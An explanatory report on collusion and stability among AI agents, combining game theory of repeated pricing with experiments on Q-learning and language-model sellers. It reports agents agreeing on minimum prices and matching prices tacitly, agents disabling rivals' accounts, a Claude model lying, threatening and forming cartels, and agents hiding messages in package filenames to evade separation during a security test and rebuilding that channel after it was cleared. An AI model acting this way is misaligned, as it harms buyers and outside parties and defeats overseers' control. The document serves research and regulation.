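# Collusion, dependence and stability in multi-agent AI systems

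## What do collusion, exploitation, dependence and stability mean for AI agents?

AI agents increasingly interact by bargaining, setting prices, dividing up work and sharing computers. Researchers who study these interactions take most of their terms from the economics of competition and from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act on its surroundings. Most agents today consist of a large language model and software that turns the model's output into actions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe an agent's work as a loop in which it plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know,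 for example by sending messages or editing a shared file.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace where AI agents running on the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. The agents haggled in ordinary language and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without a person approving any sale. Agents can also work as a team. In a trial described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws, using a shared forum and reviewing each other's findings. They reported 266 flaws. In the parts of the code that a set of unconnected agents also searched, the team did about as well as those agents for the computing it used. In a further experiment, three agents on a shared server were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and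 none knew about the others. They soon took each other for saboteurs and began disabling each other's accounts.

Multi-agent AI systems are still new outside experiments. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they had not yet seen any deliberately connect different agents across several business functions. Agents still interact when assistants acting for different employees edit the same document or calendar, and commercial coding agents already start worker agents for parts of a job. Reid and colleagues caution that words such as "negotiate" and "collude" describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, and do not imply understanding or intent.

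### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two online shops sell the same product, and each lets an agent choose a high or low price for the day. The table shows each shop's profit for the day in hundreds of dollars, with agent A's shop listed first.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A charges low** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B charges high, A earns 3 by matching and 5 by undercutting. If B charges low, A earns 0 by staying high and 1 by going low. A earns more with the low price either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both charge low and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by charging high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story of two suspects who each do better by betraying the other. They call the high price "cooperation" and the low price "defection", even though the high price hurts shoppers, whose losses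 are not in the table.

The low-price outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. Economists measure collusion against the competitive price, which is the equilibrium price when the market is played once.

The payoffs change when the agents set prices every day. Suppose each agent starts with the high price and switches permanently to the low price if its rival ever undercuts it. The effect of this threat depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next round's payoff relative to this round's. (It can also stand for the chance that there is a next round.) At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the price high forever is worth 3 + 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9² + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Undercutting brings 5 today and 1 on every later day, which is worth 5 + 9 = 14. Neither agent gains by deviating,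 so the high price is now an equilibrium too. At a discount factor of 0.3, the totals are about 4.3 for keeping the price high and 5.4 for undercutting, so undercutting is worth more. The threshold at which the better choice changes lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The switch to low prices works as a sanction, which is any loss imposed on a party for breaking a rule or norm.

Charging a low price every day is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. The theory narrows down which outcomes can last but does not predict which one a given pair of agents will reach.

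It also assumes that an agent deviates alone, but agents running on the same model may deviate together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a near copy of itself should expect the copy to choose as it does, and should therefore cooperate even in a game played once. The standard objection is that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever its copy does. In practice, similarity may not help. Anthropic found that its agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time. The company expects more varied behaviour outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and do not all run on Claude.

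### Q-learning agents and language-model agents

Much of the research on algorithmic pricing uses a far simpler program. A Q-learning agent learns by trial and error which action pays best in each situation, without using language. It keeps a table with one number, Q, for each pair of situation and action, an estimate of all the profit that will follow. In the two-shop game, with yesterday's two prices as the situation, there are four situations and two actions, hence eight numbers. After each round the agent corrects one of them:

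new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here δ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose α = 0.1, δ = 0.9, and the agent's estimate for charging high after a day on which both charged high is 20. The agent charges high, earns 3, and returns to the same situation, where its highest estimate is 20. The new estimate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 20) = 20.1. The agent usually picks the action with the higher estimate, but occasionally picks at random to learn whether another action earns more. The table contains no explicit model of a rival.

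A language-model agent has already learned a great deal from human text, including about price wars and cartels, before it begins a task. It takes instructions in words and can write to a competitor in the first round. During a task, it usually adapts by using a record of earlier steps, while the underlying model stays fixed. Findings about Q-learning agents therefore do not automatically apply to language-model agents, or vice versa. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites both kinds of agent as evidence that AI systems collude, although the mechanisms have little in common. The Q-learning sellers it cites came to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages, while the language-model agents hid messages to each other in ordinary prose.

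### When cooperation counts as collusion

Collusion is coordination that benefits the parties involved at others' expense and either breaks a rule or defeats the system's purpose. Agents may behave the same way when they collude as when they cooperate. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Each did better by sending more requests, and together they overloaded the system. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on common rules. In another experiment, three to eight selling agents, each told to maximise its own profit, were given a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

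In an agreement to send fewer requests, as in an agreement not to undercut each other on price, each agent gives up a gain it could take alone on the understanding that the others will do the same. Limiting requests harms no one outside the group and lets the system do its job, but agreeing not to undercut makes buyers pay more, and real firms that did so would break competition law.

Explicit collusion rests on an agreement the parties communicate, such as minimum prices set over a private channel. Tacit collusion arises when each party reacts to the others' observed actions. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes it as the ability of a few sellers to coordinate on higher prices or profits without an explicit agreement. When Anthropic removed every direct channel between its agents, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings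 board.

Buyers can pay as much under tacit as under explicit collusion, yet the law treats the two differently. A finding of illegal agreement traditionally requires some proof of contact, and tacit collusion normally falls outside antitrust law, according to *OECD workshop addresses algorithms and collusion issues*, a note by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. *Package deal*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, attributes the difference to how each field defines collusion, with economists looking for a pattern of reward and punishment that keeps prices above the competitive level and lawyers looking for an agreement or concerted conduct. The difference matters more with algorithms, which could let firms replace explicit collusion with tacit coordination, as the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) warned.

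The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may be less clear for AI agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents can act in a coordinated way without exchanging messages because of a common cause, such as the same training.

AI agents can also collude outside markets. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, recounts how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in 2026. The setting was meant to keep the agents independent, but according to Anderson, they used filenames in a compromised software package manager as a hidden message board. This is collusion, even with no price to measure, because the agents breached that separation and harmed an outside company. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of telling harmful coordination from useful coordination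 the boundary problem, and they consider it unsolved.

### Exploitation, dependence and mutualism

Exploitation means gaining by taking value that another party would keep under fair dealing or full information. Anthropic's marketplace offers a borderline case. In some rounds, a stronger model, Opus, represented some employees and a weaker one, Haiku, represented others. The same broken folding bicycle, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Across items that sold repeatedly, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average, against a median price of $12. Participants rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a scale where 4 is the midpoint. Anthropic describes a disadvantage that people did not notice. This could count as exploitation under the full-information test, because a seller who knew of the gap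 might have refused the weaker agent, but it is harder to call it exploitation under the fair-dealing test, because nobody deceived anyone about the bicycle.

Mutualism is a relationship that leaves each party better off than it would be without the other, and it can coexist with exploitation. If the bicycle's owner would have accepted as little as $20, selling it for $38 leaves the owner $18 better off than not selling, but $27 worse off than the sale Opus made.

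Dependence is how much one party would lose if another withdrew what it supplies. This loss can far exceed the original benefit. Suppose a firm earns 90 with its own programmers and 100 after it hires a supplier's coding agents. The programmers then leave, so the firm would earn only 40 if the supplier withdrew. The firm gained 10 by hiring the agents but would now lose 60 without them. The supplier has thousands of other customers and would lose little if the arrangement ended. Reid and colleagues observe that organisations can now buy in agents without technical expertise of their own, and note the risk of relying on a supplier. Unequal dependence also affects bargaining through each party's disagreement point, which is what that party gets if bargaining fails.

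### Three meanings of "stable"

People who call an arrangement stable may mean any of three properties, and an arrangement can have one without the others.

**Equilibrium stability** means that no party gains by deviating alone, as in a Nash equilibrium. The high price in the two-shop game is stable in this sense when the discount factor is 0.9.

A population has **evolutionary stability** if a rare variant cannot spread in it. For AI agents, developers and customers do the selecting by copying designs that perform well and dropping those that don't. If E(X, Y) is what design X earns against design Y, a resident design R keeps out a rare variant V when E(R, R) is greater than E(V, R), or when those are equal and E(R, V) is greater than E(V, V). A population in which every agent charges high until a rival undercuts it can be in Nash equilibrium without being evolutionarily stable. If a few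 agents that charge high no matter what are added, all four quantities equal 30, so selection does not stop their share from drifting upward. Once they are common, a design that always charges low earns 5 a day against each of them, worth 50 in all, so it spreads and the high price falls.

**Robustness to shocks** means that the arrangement survives a change from outside, such as a changed reward or a replaced member. If a bulk order raised the undercutter's profit on one day from 5 to 25, undercutting would be worth 25 + 9 = 34, more than the 30 from holding firm. Petit (2015), in *Re-Pricing Through Disruption in Tacitly Collusive Oligopolies*, makes the same distinction for human firms. Deviation undermines tacit collusion from within, while disruption undermines it from outside, through a radical innovation, a low-cost entrant or a tax reform. He adds that the firms may be able to restore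 their arrangement afterwards. Similarly, Anderson reports that OpenAI's agents eventually set up their message board again after the company, which had not detected the board, cleared it.

A shock can also bring down many agents at once because they share a model, a context or an environment. That is correlated failure.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and by what the people responsible for the system want from the agents.

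| Failure | Agents' goals | Desired behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Two driving agents follow different road conventions |
| Conflict | Different but overlapping | Cooperation | Three agents fight over one server |
| Collusion | Usually different but overlapping | Competition or independence | Sellers' agents agree on minimum prices |

The driving example comes from an experiment by Hammond and colleagues. They trained one copy of a language model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which call for yielding to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating. They don't expect the same of conflict and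 collusion, where greater capability may make outcomes worse.

They define conflict as any outcome, among agents with partly opposed goals, in which one agent could be made better off without making another worse off. Both shops charging low prices would count as conflict if only the two agents' interests mattered, but market rules exist to produce that result.

The scheme is less useful for describing how agents divide a gain. Selling the bicycle at $38 instead of $65 moves $27 from one person to another and wastes nothing, so it is neither miscoordination nor conflict, and no group colluded. Hammond and colleagues list inequality between people with better and worse agents separately, among the ethical implications. Analyzing people's dependence on AI systems also requires tools beyond the three categories.

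Guarding against one failure can also lead to another. Anthropic trained a Claude model to resist manipulation by hostile agents, alongside training for business tasks. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, the model then lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model.

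## When does collusion pay for agents that pursue their own gain?

In the two-shop game, the threat of permanent low prices kept both agents at the high price when the discount factor was 0.9, but not when it was 0.3. Modelling a market where sellers can choose any price shows how high the discount factor must be for the threat to work, and what changes that threshold. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such a market to predict when pricing agents will collude, then tests the predictions on language-model agents.

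### The repeated pricing game

Two sellers set their prices at the same moment in each round, and the rounds continue with no known end. Each seller's sales are

Q = a − b·p + d·(rival's price)

Here p is the seller's own price and a reflects the size of the market. A seller loses b sales for each unit it adds to its own price and gains d sales for each unit its rival adds. Let a = 10, b = 2 and d = 1, and let each item cost 1 to supply. A seller's profit for the round is then (p − 1) × (10 − 2p + rival's price).

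The price that maximises this profit is 3 + (rival's price)/4. Each seller's price is the best reply to the other's only when both charge 4, so 4 is the competitive price. If they chose a common price to maximise their joint profit, they would charge 5.5.

| | Own price | Rival's price | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Both collude | 5.5 | 5.5 | 20.25 |
| Undercutting the rival | 4 | 5.5 | 22.5 |
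| Undercut by the rival | 5.5 | 4 | 13.5 |

Game theorists call the threat from the two-shop game a grim trigger strategy: charge the high price until someone undercuts, then charge the competitive price for ever. Write C for the collusive profit, D for the profit in the round of the deviation, N for the competitive profit and δ for the discount factor. Colluding for ever is worth C / (1 − δ). Undercutting brings D once and N in every later round, which is worth D + δN / (1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that colluding is worth at least as much when C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, or

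δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

With these numbers the threshold is (22.5 − 20.25) / (22.5 − 18) = 0.5. The two-shop game has the same threshold, (5 − 3) / (5 − 1). The threat is credible because competing is itself an equilibrium. Once one seller charges 4 permanently, the other can do no better than charge 4 too.

Keppo and colleagues allow each seller only the collusive and the competitive price. A seller free to choose any price would undercut by less. Its best reply to a rival's price of 5.5 is 3 + 5.5/4 = 4.375, which earns 22.78 and raises the threshold to 2.53 / 4.78, or about 0.53.

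The threshold also rises with the price the sellers aim for. If they aim for x above the competitive price of 4 and a deviator picks its best undercut, the threshold is 9x / (24 + x). It is 0.53 for a price of 5.5 and 0.36 for a price of 5, and it approaches zero as the target price approaches 4. At a price of 4.1, the best undercut gains a seller only about 0.01, while each later round of competition costs it 0.29. So in this market, impatience limits how far agents can raise the price, but agents that give any weight to the future can keep it at least slightly above the competitive level.

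### Unequal patience, poor sight and more sellers

Both sellers must meet the threshold, so the less patient one sets the limit. Suppose one agent has a discount factor of 0.95 and the other 0.3. The patient agent would hold to a price of 5.5, but the impatient one would undercut it. The highest common price that both would hold to is about 4.83. A firm can sometimes set an AI agent's patience. Keppo and colleagues treat it as the profit horizon that a firm writes into the agent's instructions.

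A threat also deters less if the rival may not see the undercut. Suppose it detects one with probability ρ, and otherwise both carry on as before. The threshold becomes

(D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

In the worked market, with an undercut to 4, the threshold simplifies to 1 / (1 + ρ). It is 0.5 when the rival sees every undercut, 0.67 when it sees half of them and 0.91 when it sees one in ten. Each seller's threshold depends on how well its rival can see its prices. If only one agent has good data on its rival's prices, that agent has more reason to cheat, because its undercutting is likely to go unnoticed.

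This version leaves out false alarms. In real markets, a firm's sales can fall because a rival cheated or because demand is weak. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. The price drops both when a member overproduces and when demand is weak. If it drops low enough, the members compete for a limited time and then return to colluding. Weak demand can therefore start a price war even when nobody has cheated. The members cannot ignore low prices, because each could then overproduce in secret and blame demand.

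Under a grim trigger, false alarms greatly reduce the gain from collusion. At a discount factor of 0.9, colluding in the worked market is worth 2.25 / (1 − 0.9) = 22.5 more to each seller than competing. If one round in ten sets off a permanent price war by mistake, the gain falls to 2.25 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 11.8. Shorter price wars can also deter cheating. Two rounds of competition cost a cheating seller 2.25 × 0.9 + 2.25 × 0.81 = 3.85, more than the 2.25 it gains by cutting its price to 4.

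The cartel must choose which prices set off a price war as well as how long the war lasts. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, found that the best symmetric schemes in Green and Porter's model can be as simple as members only ever producing one of two quantities. Pearce later explained the logic in a passage reproduced in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). After each round of the best equilibrium, the members either restart it or begin the worst one. A milder punishment would deter cheating only if a wider range of prices triggered it, and that range would be worse at distinguishing cheating from bad luck.

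Adding sellers makes collusion harder to sustain. Take Bertrand competition, for example, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every sale. If N sellers share a monopoly profit equally, each gets 1/N of it. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of that profit once, but competition afterwards leaves every seller with no profit. The threshold is therefore 1 − 1/N, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Having more sellers may also make it harder to work out who cheated.

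### The folk theorem

These conditions show when one particular high price can last. The folk theorem, which game theorists passed around in the 1950s before anyone published it, is more general. If the game has no known end and the players are patient enough, then some equilibrium delivers any given set of average payoffs that the players can produce and that gives each player more than the others could hold it down to.

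In the example market, any common price between 4 and 7 gives both sellers more than the competitive profit of 18, so a grim trigger can sustain it between patient agents. They could get stuck at 6.9, earning 18.29 each, although both would earn more at 5.5. They could also divide the gains unevenly, with one charging 5.3 and earning 18.49 while the other charges 4.9 and earns 21.45. Harsher threats can sustain prices below the competitive level. A seller can still earn about 10.1 when its rival charges no more than cost, so there is an equilibrium where both charge 3 and earn 14 because deviating would lead to lower profits.

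Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) prove in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that the set of average equilibrium payoffs never shrinks as the discount factor rises, so greater patience can add possible payoffs but not remove them. In this market, a known final round rules out collusion. Neither seller can be punished after the last round, so both compete in it. They therefore have no future collusion to lose in the round before, so they compete then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

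The folk theorem gives no reason to expect 5.5 over 4 or 6.9. The outcome depends on how the agents arrive at their strategies, and software agents often do so through a learning algorithm.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can stay above the competitive level without threats, even when every seller is maximising its profit. Economists who define collusion by reward and punishment usually argue that this is impossible.

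In a simple model, a buyer takes one unit per round from the cheaper of two sellers, at any price up to a maximum. If that maximum is $1, prices are in whole cents and there are no production costs, a monopolist would charge $1. Competing sellers would undercut each other until the price was 2 cents or less.

One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the difference between what the algorithm earned and what it would have earned by charging the best single price, chosen in hindsight, in every round. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the rival does. The other seller, the optimiser, picks its price at random each round with fixed odds, regardless of what the learner charges, so it cannot punish the learner for its prices.

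Suppose the optimiser picks its price at random each round, with every price from 1 cent to $1 equally likely. If the learner charges 50 cents, it makes the sale about half the time and averages 25 cents a round. It would average about 21 cents if it charged 30, and about 16 if it charged 80. Since the odds never change, the learner can avoid regret only by charging close to 50 cents in nearly every round. The optimiser then makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price. This happens about half the time, at an average price of 25 cents, so the optimiser earns about 12.5 cents a round. The buyer pays an average of 37.5 cents, the sum of the two sellers' earnings.

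The optimiser can do better with different odds. Ignoring rounding to whole cents, its best plan is to charge about $1 in 37% of rounds and otherwise draw a price between 37 cents and $1, so that the chance of its price exceeding x is 0.37/x. Any price x in that range then earns the learner an average of x × 0.37/x, or 37 cents a round, because a higher price makes up for the lost sales. Putting slightly more probability on 99 cents makes 98 cents the learner's best choice. The learner then sells at 98 cents in about 37% of rounds, and the optimiser sells in the rest at an average of about 58 cents. Each earns roughly 37 cents a round, and the buyer pays about 74 cents.

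Arunachaleswaran and colleagues then show that the learner also profits from the high prices under any strategy that earns the optimiser at least as much as uniformly random pricing. If the optimiser earns an average of c per round, it must have charged at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. Had the learner always charged c/2, it would have made at least half the sales in those rounds and averaged at least ½ × c/2 × c/2 = c²/8 per round overall. Its no-regret guarantee means that it actually averaged at least that, minus a shortfall that vanishes over time.

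The guaranteed amounts are tiny. For random pricing, the proof guarantees the optimiser only 6/625 of the monopoly price, or about one cent in this example. The theorem matters because that minimum stays the same as the price steps get finer, while the competitive price falls towards zero. The evidence for near-monopoly prices is a numerical calculation for up to 200 possible prices, in which the average price was close to 2/e (about 74%) of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues have not proved that this holds for every number of prices.

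The last step is to show that neither seller would want a different algorithm. This requires the learner to have a stronger property called no-swap-regret. For each price it charged, it could not have earned noticeably more by replacing every use of that price with some other one. Against such a learner, no algorithm, even one that makes threats, earns appreciably more over a long run than the best fixed odds. Against fixed odds, a learner without regret does as well as it can. The two algorithms therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms.

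This result depends little on patience. The learner charges 98 cents because that price earns it the most against the optimiser's current odds, and it faces no threat of future punishment. The optimiser, however, could earn far more for a while by charging 97 cents every round, but the learner would then lose its sales and its algorithm would start cutting its price. Those cuts would have the effect of a punishment, although nobody designed them to deter anything and the learner would react in the same way to any lasting change in its sales.

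### Which learning agents end up competing

High prices disappear if the optimiser also switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm, since Hartline and others have shown that two such algorithms end up at competitive prices. Ordinary no-regret algorithms don't guarantee competitive prices. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, construct pairs of no-regret agents that reach arbitrarily high prices in a market where customers always buy from one seller or the other. However, *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites a proof that when every seller in a Bertrand market uses a no-regret algorithm, the price approaches the competitive level as sellers are added.

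Nisan and Zerah identify a broad class of agents, called "domination-avoiding", that cannot collude with each other. Such an agent learns to almost never take an action that has done worse than one particular alternative in nearly every round so far. The worked market shows why this prevents collusion. If no seller charges more than 5.5, the best reply is never above 4.375, so in every round any higher price earns less than 4.375 would. Both agents learn to drop those higher prices. The best reply is then never above about 4.09, so they drop everything above that too, and the range keeps closing in on 4. Prices that are too low drop out in the same way. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a similar result for many standard no-regret algorithms, but their bound on the number of rounds needed is astronomical even with 20 possible prices. Nisan and Zerah's simulations are more encouraging,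 with two such algorithms settling at the competitive price.

The optimiser with fixed odds falls outside this class because it keeps charging $1 although that price loses the sale in almost every round. Q-learning agents fall outside it because their estimates count later profit, so they can learn to pass up a gain today that leads to a price war tomorrow. An agent that remembers past prices but learns only from immediate profit cannot do this, and Nisan and Zerah therefore attribute Q-learning agents' ability to collude to foresight rather than memory. They see the exclusion of agents with foresight as the main limit of their result, because sufficiently clever agents will look ahead and may be able to collude.

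Simple errors can also raise prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a finding by Hansen and others that two identical programs with no randomness always try the same price at the same time, so they never observe the effect of undercutting. In the worked market, each program's sales would appear to follow 10 − p instead of 10 − 2p + rival's price. Under that mistaken estimate, the best price is 5.5, the same as the joint-profit price. According to work cited in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), Q-learning agents with too little memory to learn rewards and punishments can also reach high prices through statistical errors in their estimates. These cases do fit the economists' description of a failure to optimise, and they look fragile because a seller that varied its price independently of its rival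 would discover that undercutting is profitable.

Researchers disagree about whether high prices without threats count as collusion. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Hartline says they do not, because "collusion is a two-way thing" and a single player must be able to refuse. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) accepts that collusion in the narrow sense requires several firms to keep prices high together, but follows other computer scientists in using the word for any price above the competitive level, since high prices are what harm buyers. Hartline's usage is closer to the ordinary meaning of tacit collusion, because the optimiser with fixed odds does not react to its rival. But it leaves a gap for regulators, who would find no threats if they inspected both algorithms. Roth, who helped devise the proof, also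 told Quanta that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", and that this has not historically been illegal.

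## Do AI agents that set prices collude without being told to?

Game theory cannot predict which price a given pair of agents will reach, so researchers have put agents into simulated markets, told them only to earn as much as they can, and recorded the prices. Prices usually settle above the competitive level, but that alone does not establish collusion, because agents that are bad at competing would also charge too much.

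### Q-learning sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, paired two Q-learning agents in a repeated pricing game. Each agent could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the price a monopolist selling both products would charge. It remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so it had to learn 3,375 values, one for each of the 15 prices in each of 15 × 15 situations. The discount factor was 0.95. The agents chose at random at first and experimented less over time. A session normally ended once neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 consecutive rounds, and each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions.

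To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues asked how far profits had moved from competition towards monopoly:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the sellers earn as much as if a single owner set both prices. In the earlier linear market, sellers earn 18 each when they compete and 20.25 each when they collude perfectly. If both charged 5, they would earn 20 each, a profit gain of 0.89. The Q-learning agents' average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the learning and experimentation rates in the main experiment, and 0.85 in the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely.

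They then tested why neither agent undercut the other. After the agents had finished learning, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round, then let both resume their learned strategies. Each product cost 1 to supply, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. In sessions where both agents had settled at 1.78, the rival responded to a cut of any size by lowering its own price by about 13% in the next round, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the agent that made it by 3 to 4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

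The path of prices also looks like punishment. After a small forced cut, both agents lowered their prices further before recovering, whereas a system drifting back to its resting point would have started rising at once. The agent that had been forced to cut also charged a low price as soon as it regained control, even though its rival's last price was still high, apparently because it had learned to expect a low price from its rival next. None of the agents learned a grim trigger, a strategy that answers any undercutting with a permanent price war. With so much random experimentation, one of them would soon have undercut by accident and trapped them both in such a war.

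Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that collusion needs. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 0.16, and the coarse grid of prices could account for about 0.12 of that. Agents with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, also ended up close to competition. The agents could therefore learn to compete when competing was the only rational strategy. However, the profit gain rose slightly as the discount factor fell further towards zero, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.

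An earlier experiment shows why these checks matter. In Waltman and Kaymak (2008), Q-learning agents chose quantities instead of prices and restricted output, which keeps prices up. But agents with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than the others. Those agents could not have been deterring one another, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that they had failed to learn the best strategy. The agents in Calvano and colleagues' own experiment came close to learning it. In about half the sessions, each agent's strategy was an exact best reply to the other's along the path they followed, and the average loss from imperfect replies across all sessions was 0.2%.

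The experiment's main weakness is how long the agents took to settle. At typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds, which would take 97 years at one price an hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but a firm would still have to put up with a long period of random pricing.

### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarce because firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in each station's pricing behaviour. Most of the changes they found occurred around the time the software was spreading.

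Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect their margins. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at company headquarters, which are less likely to be responses to local conditions, to predict adoption at each station. Adoption raised margins only at stations that faced competition. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. In a 2020 working paper version of the study, they estimated that margins rose 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted, and found no change where only one had.

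Better software alone does not easily explain this pattern. If the programs had only become better at estimating what drivers would pay, a station with no competitors should have gained too, and so should a lone adopter whose rival still set prices the old way. Weaker competition between adopters fits the data better. However, the study infers adoption from prices and could not examine the programs, so it does not show whether they punished price cuts.

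### Language-model sellers that cannot communicate

Unlike Q-learning agents, language models do not need a long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) assigned a GPT-4 agent to each seller in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each round, an agent received both sellers' prices for up to the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program.

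Fish and colleagues told every agent that its top priority was to maximise long-run profit, but varied a few other lines of the prompt. In the "profit prompt", they added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the "sales prompt", they encouraged riskier experiments and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. They did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars in either prompt. They ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each prompt.

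In the last 50 rounds, average prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. They were much higher with the profit prompt, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge, and the two sellers' combined profits came close to the monopoly maximum. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit prompt whether they would sell more by pricing below their competitor, the agents consistently answered yes, so a lack of knowledge about demand does not explain their higher prices.

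Fish and colleagues looked for the reason in the agents' notes. Of the 88,419 sentences in the notes, 239 mentioned a price war. By a standard measure of similarity in meaning, 221 of those were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset the simulations to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices averaged 0.039 higher than in the original runs. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. For comparison, a monopolist's mark-up in this market is about 0.92. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but erasure alone cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

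So the written reasoning influences the price, although each sentence has a small effect. The price-war sentences had a weaker effect for agents with the profit prompt (0.020) than for those with the sales prompt (0.058). Fish and colleagues take this to mean that the profit prompt already made agents wary of price wars, even when their notes did not mention them.

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that their GPT-4 results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2. The results also hold when demand is noisy or when the two firms use different kinds of algorithm. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that seller agents could come to keep prices high without any channel for coordinating. Across the wider set of competitive tasks they studied, warnings against collusion or unfair behaviour often failed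 to stop it when it benefited the agents and nothing in the environment enforced the warnings.

A merchant could easily miss collusion by its pricing agents. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it answered no. The pricing agents in their experiment had no plan to collude, and wrote about protecting profit margins, as a firm would expect.

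### Language-model sellers that can communicate

Collusion is much easier to see when agents can send messages. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game all paid the same wholesale price of 10, and they used their private channel to agree on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one of them had already written that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. This was a proposal to divide the market, which can protect sellers from competition even if they never agree on a price.

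*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* studies a different kind of market, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and trade when the offers meet. Sellers colluded more when they could communicate directly. Their tendency to collude also depended on which model they ran on, whether they were under oversight, and whether authority figures conveyed urgency.

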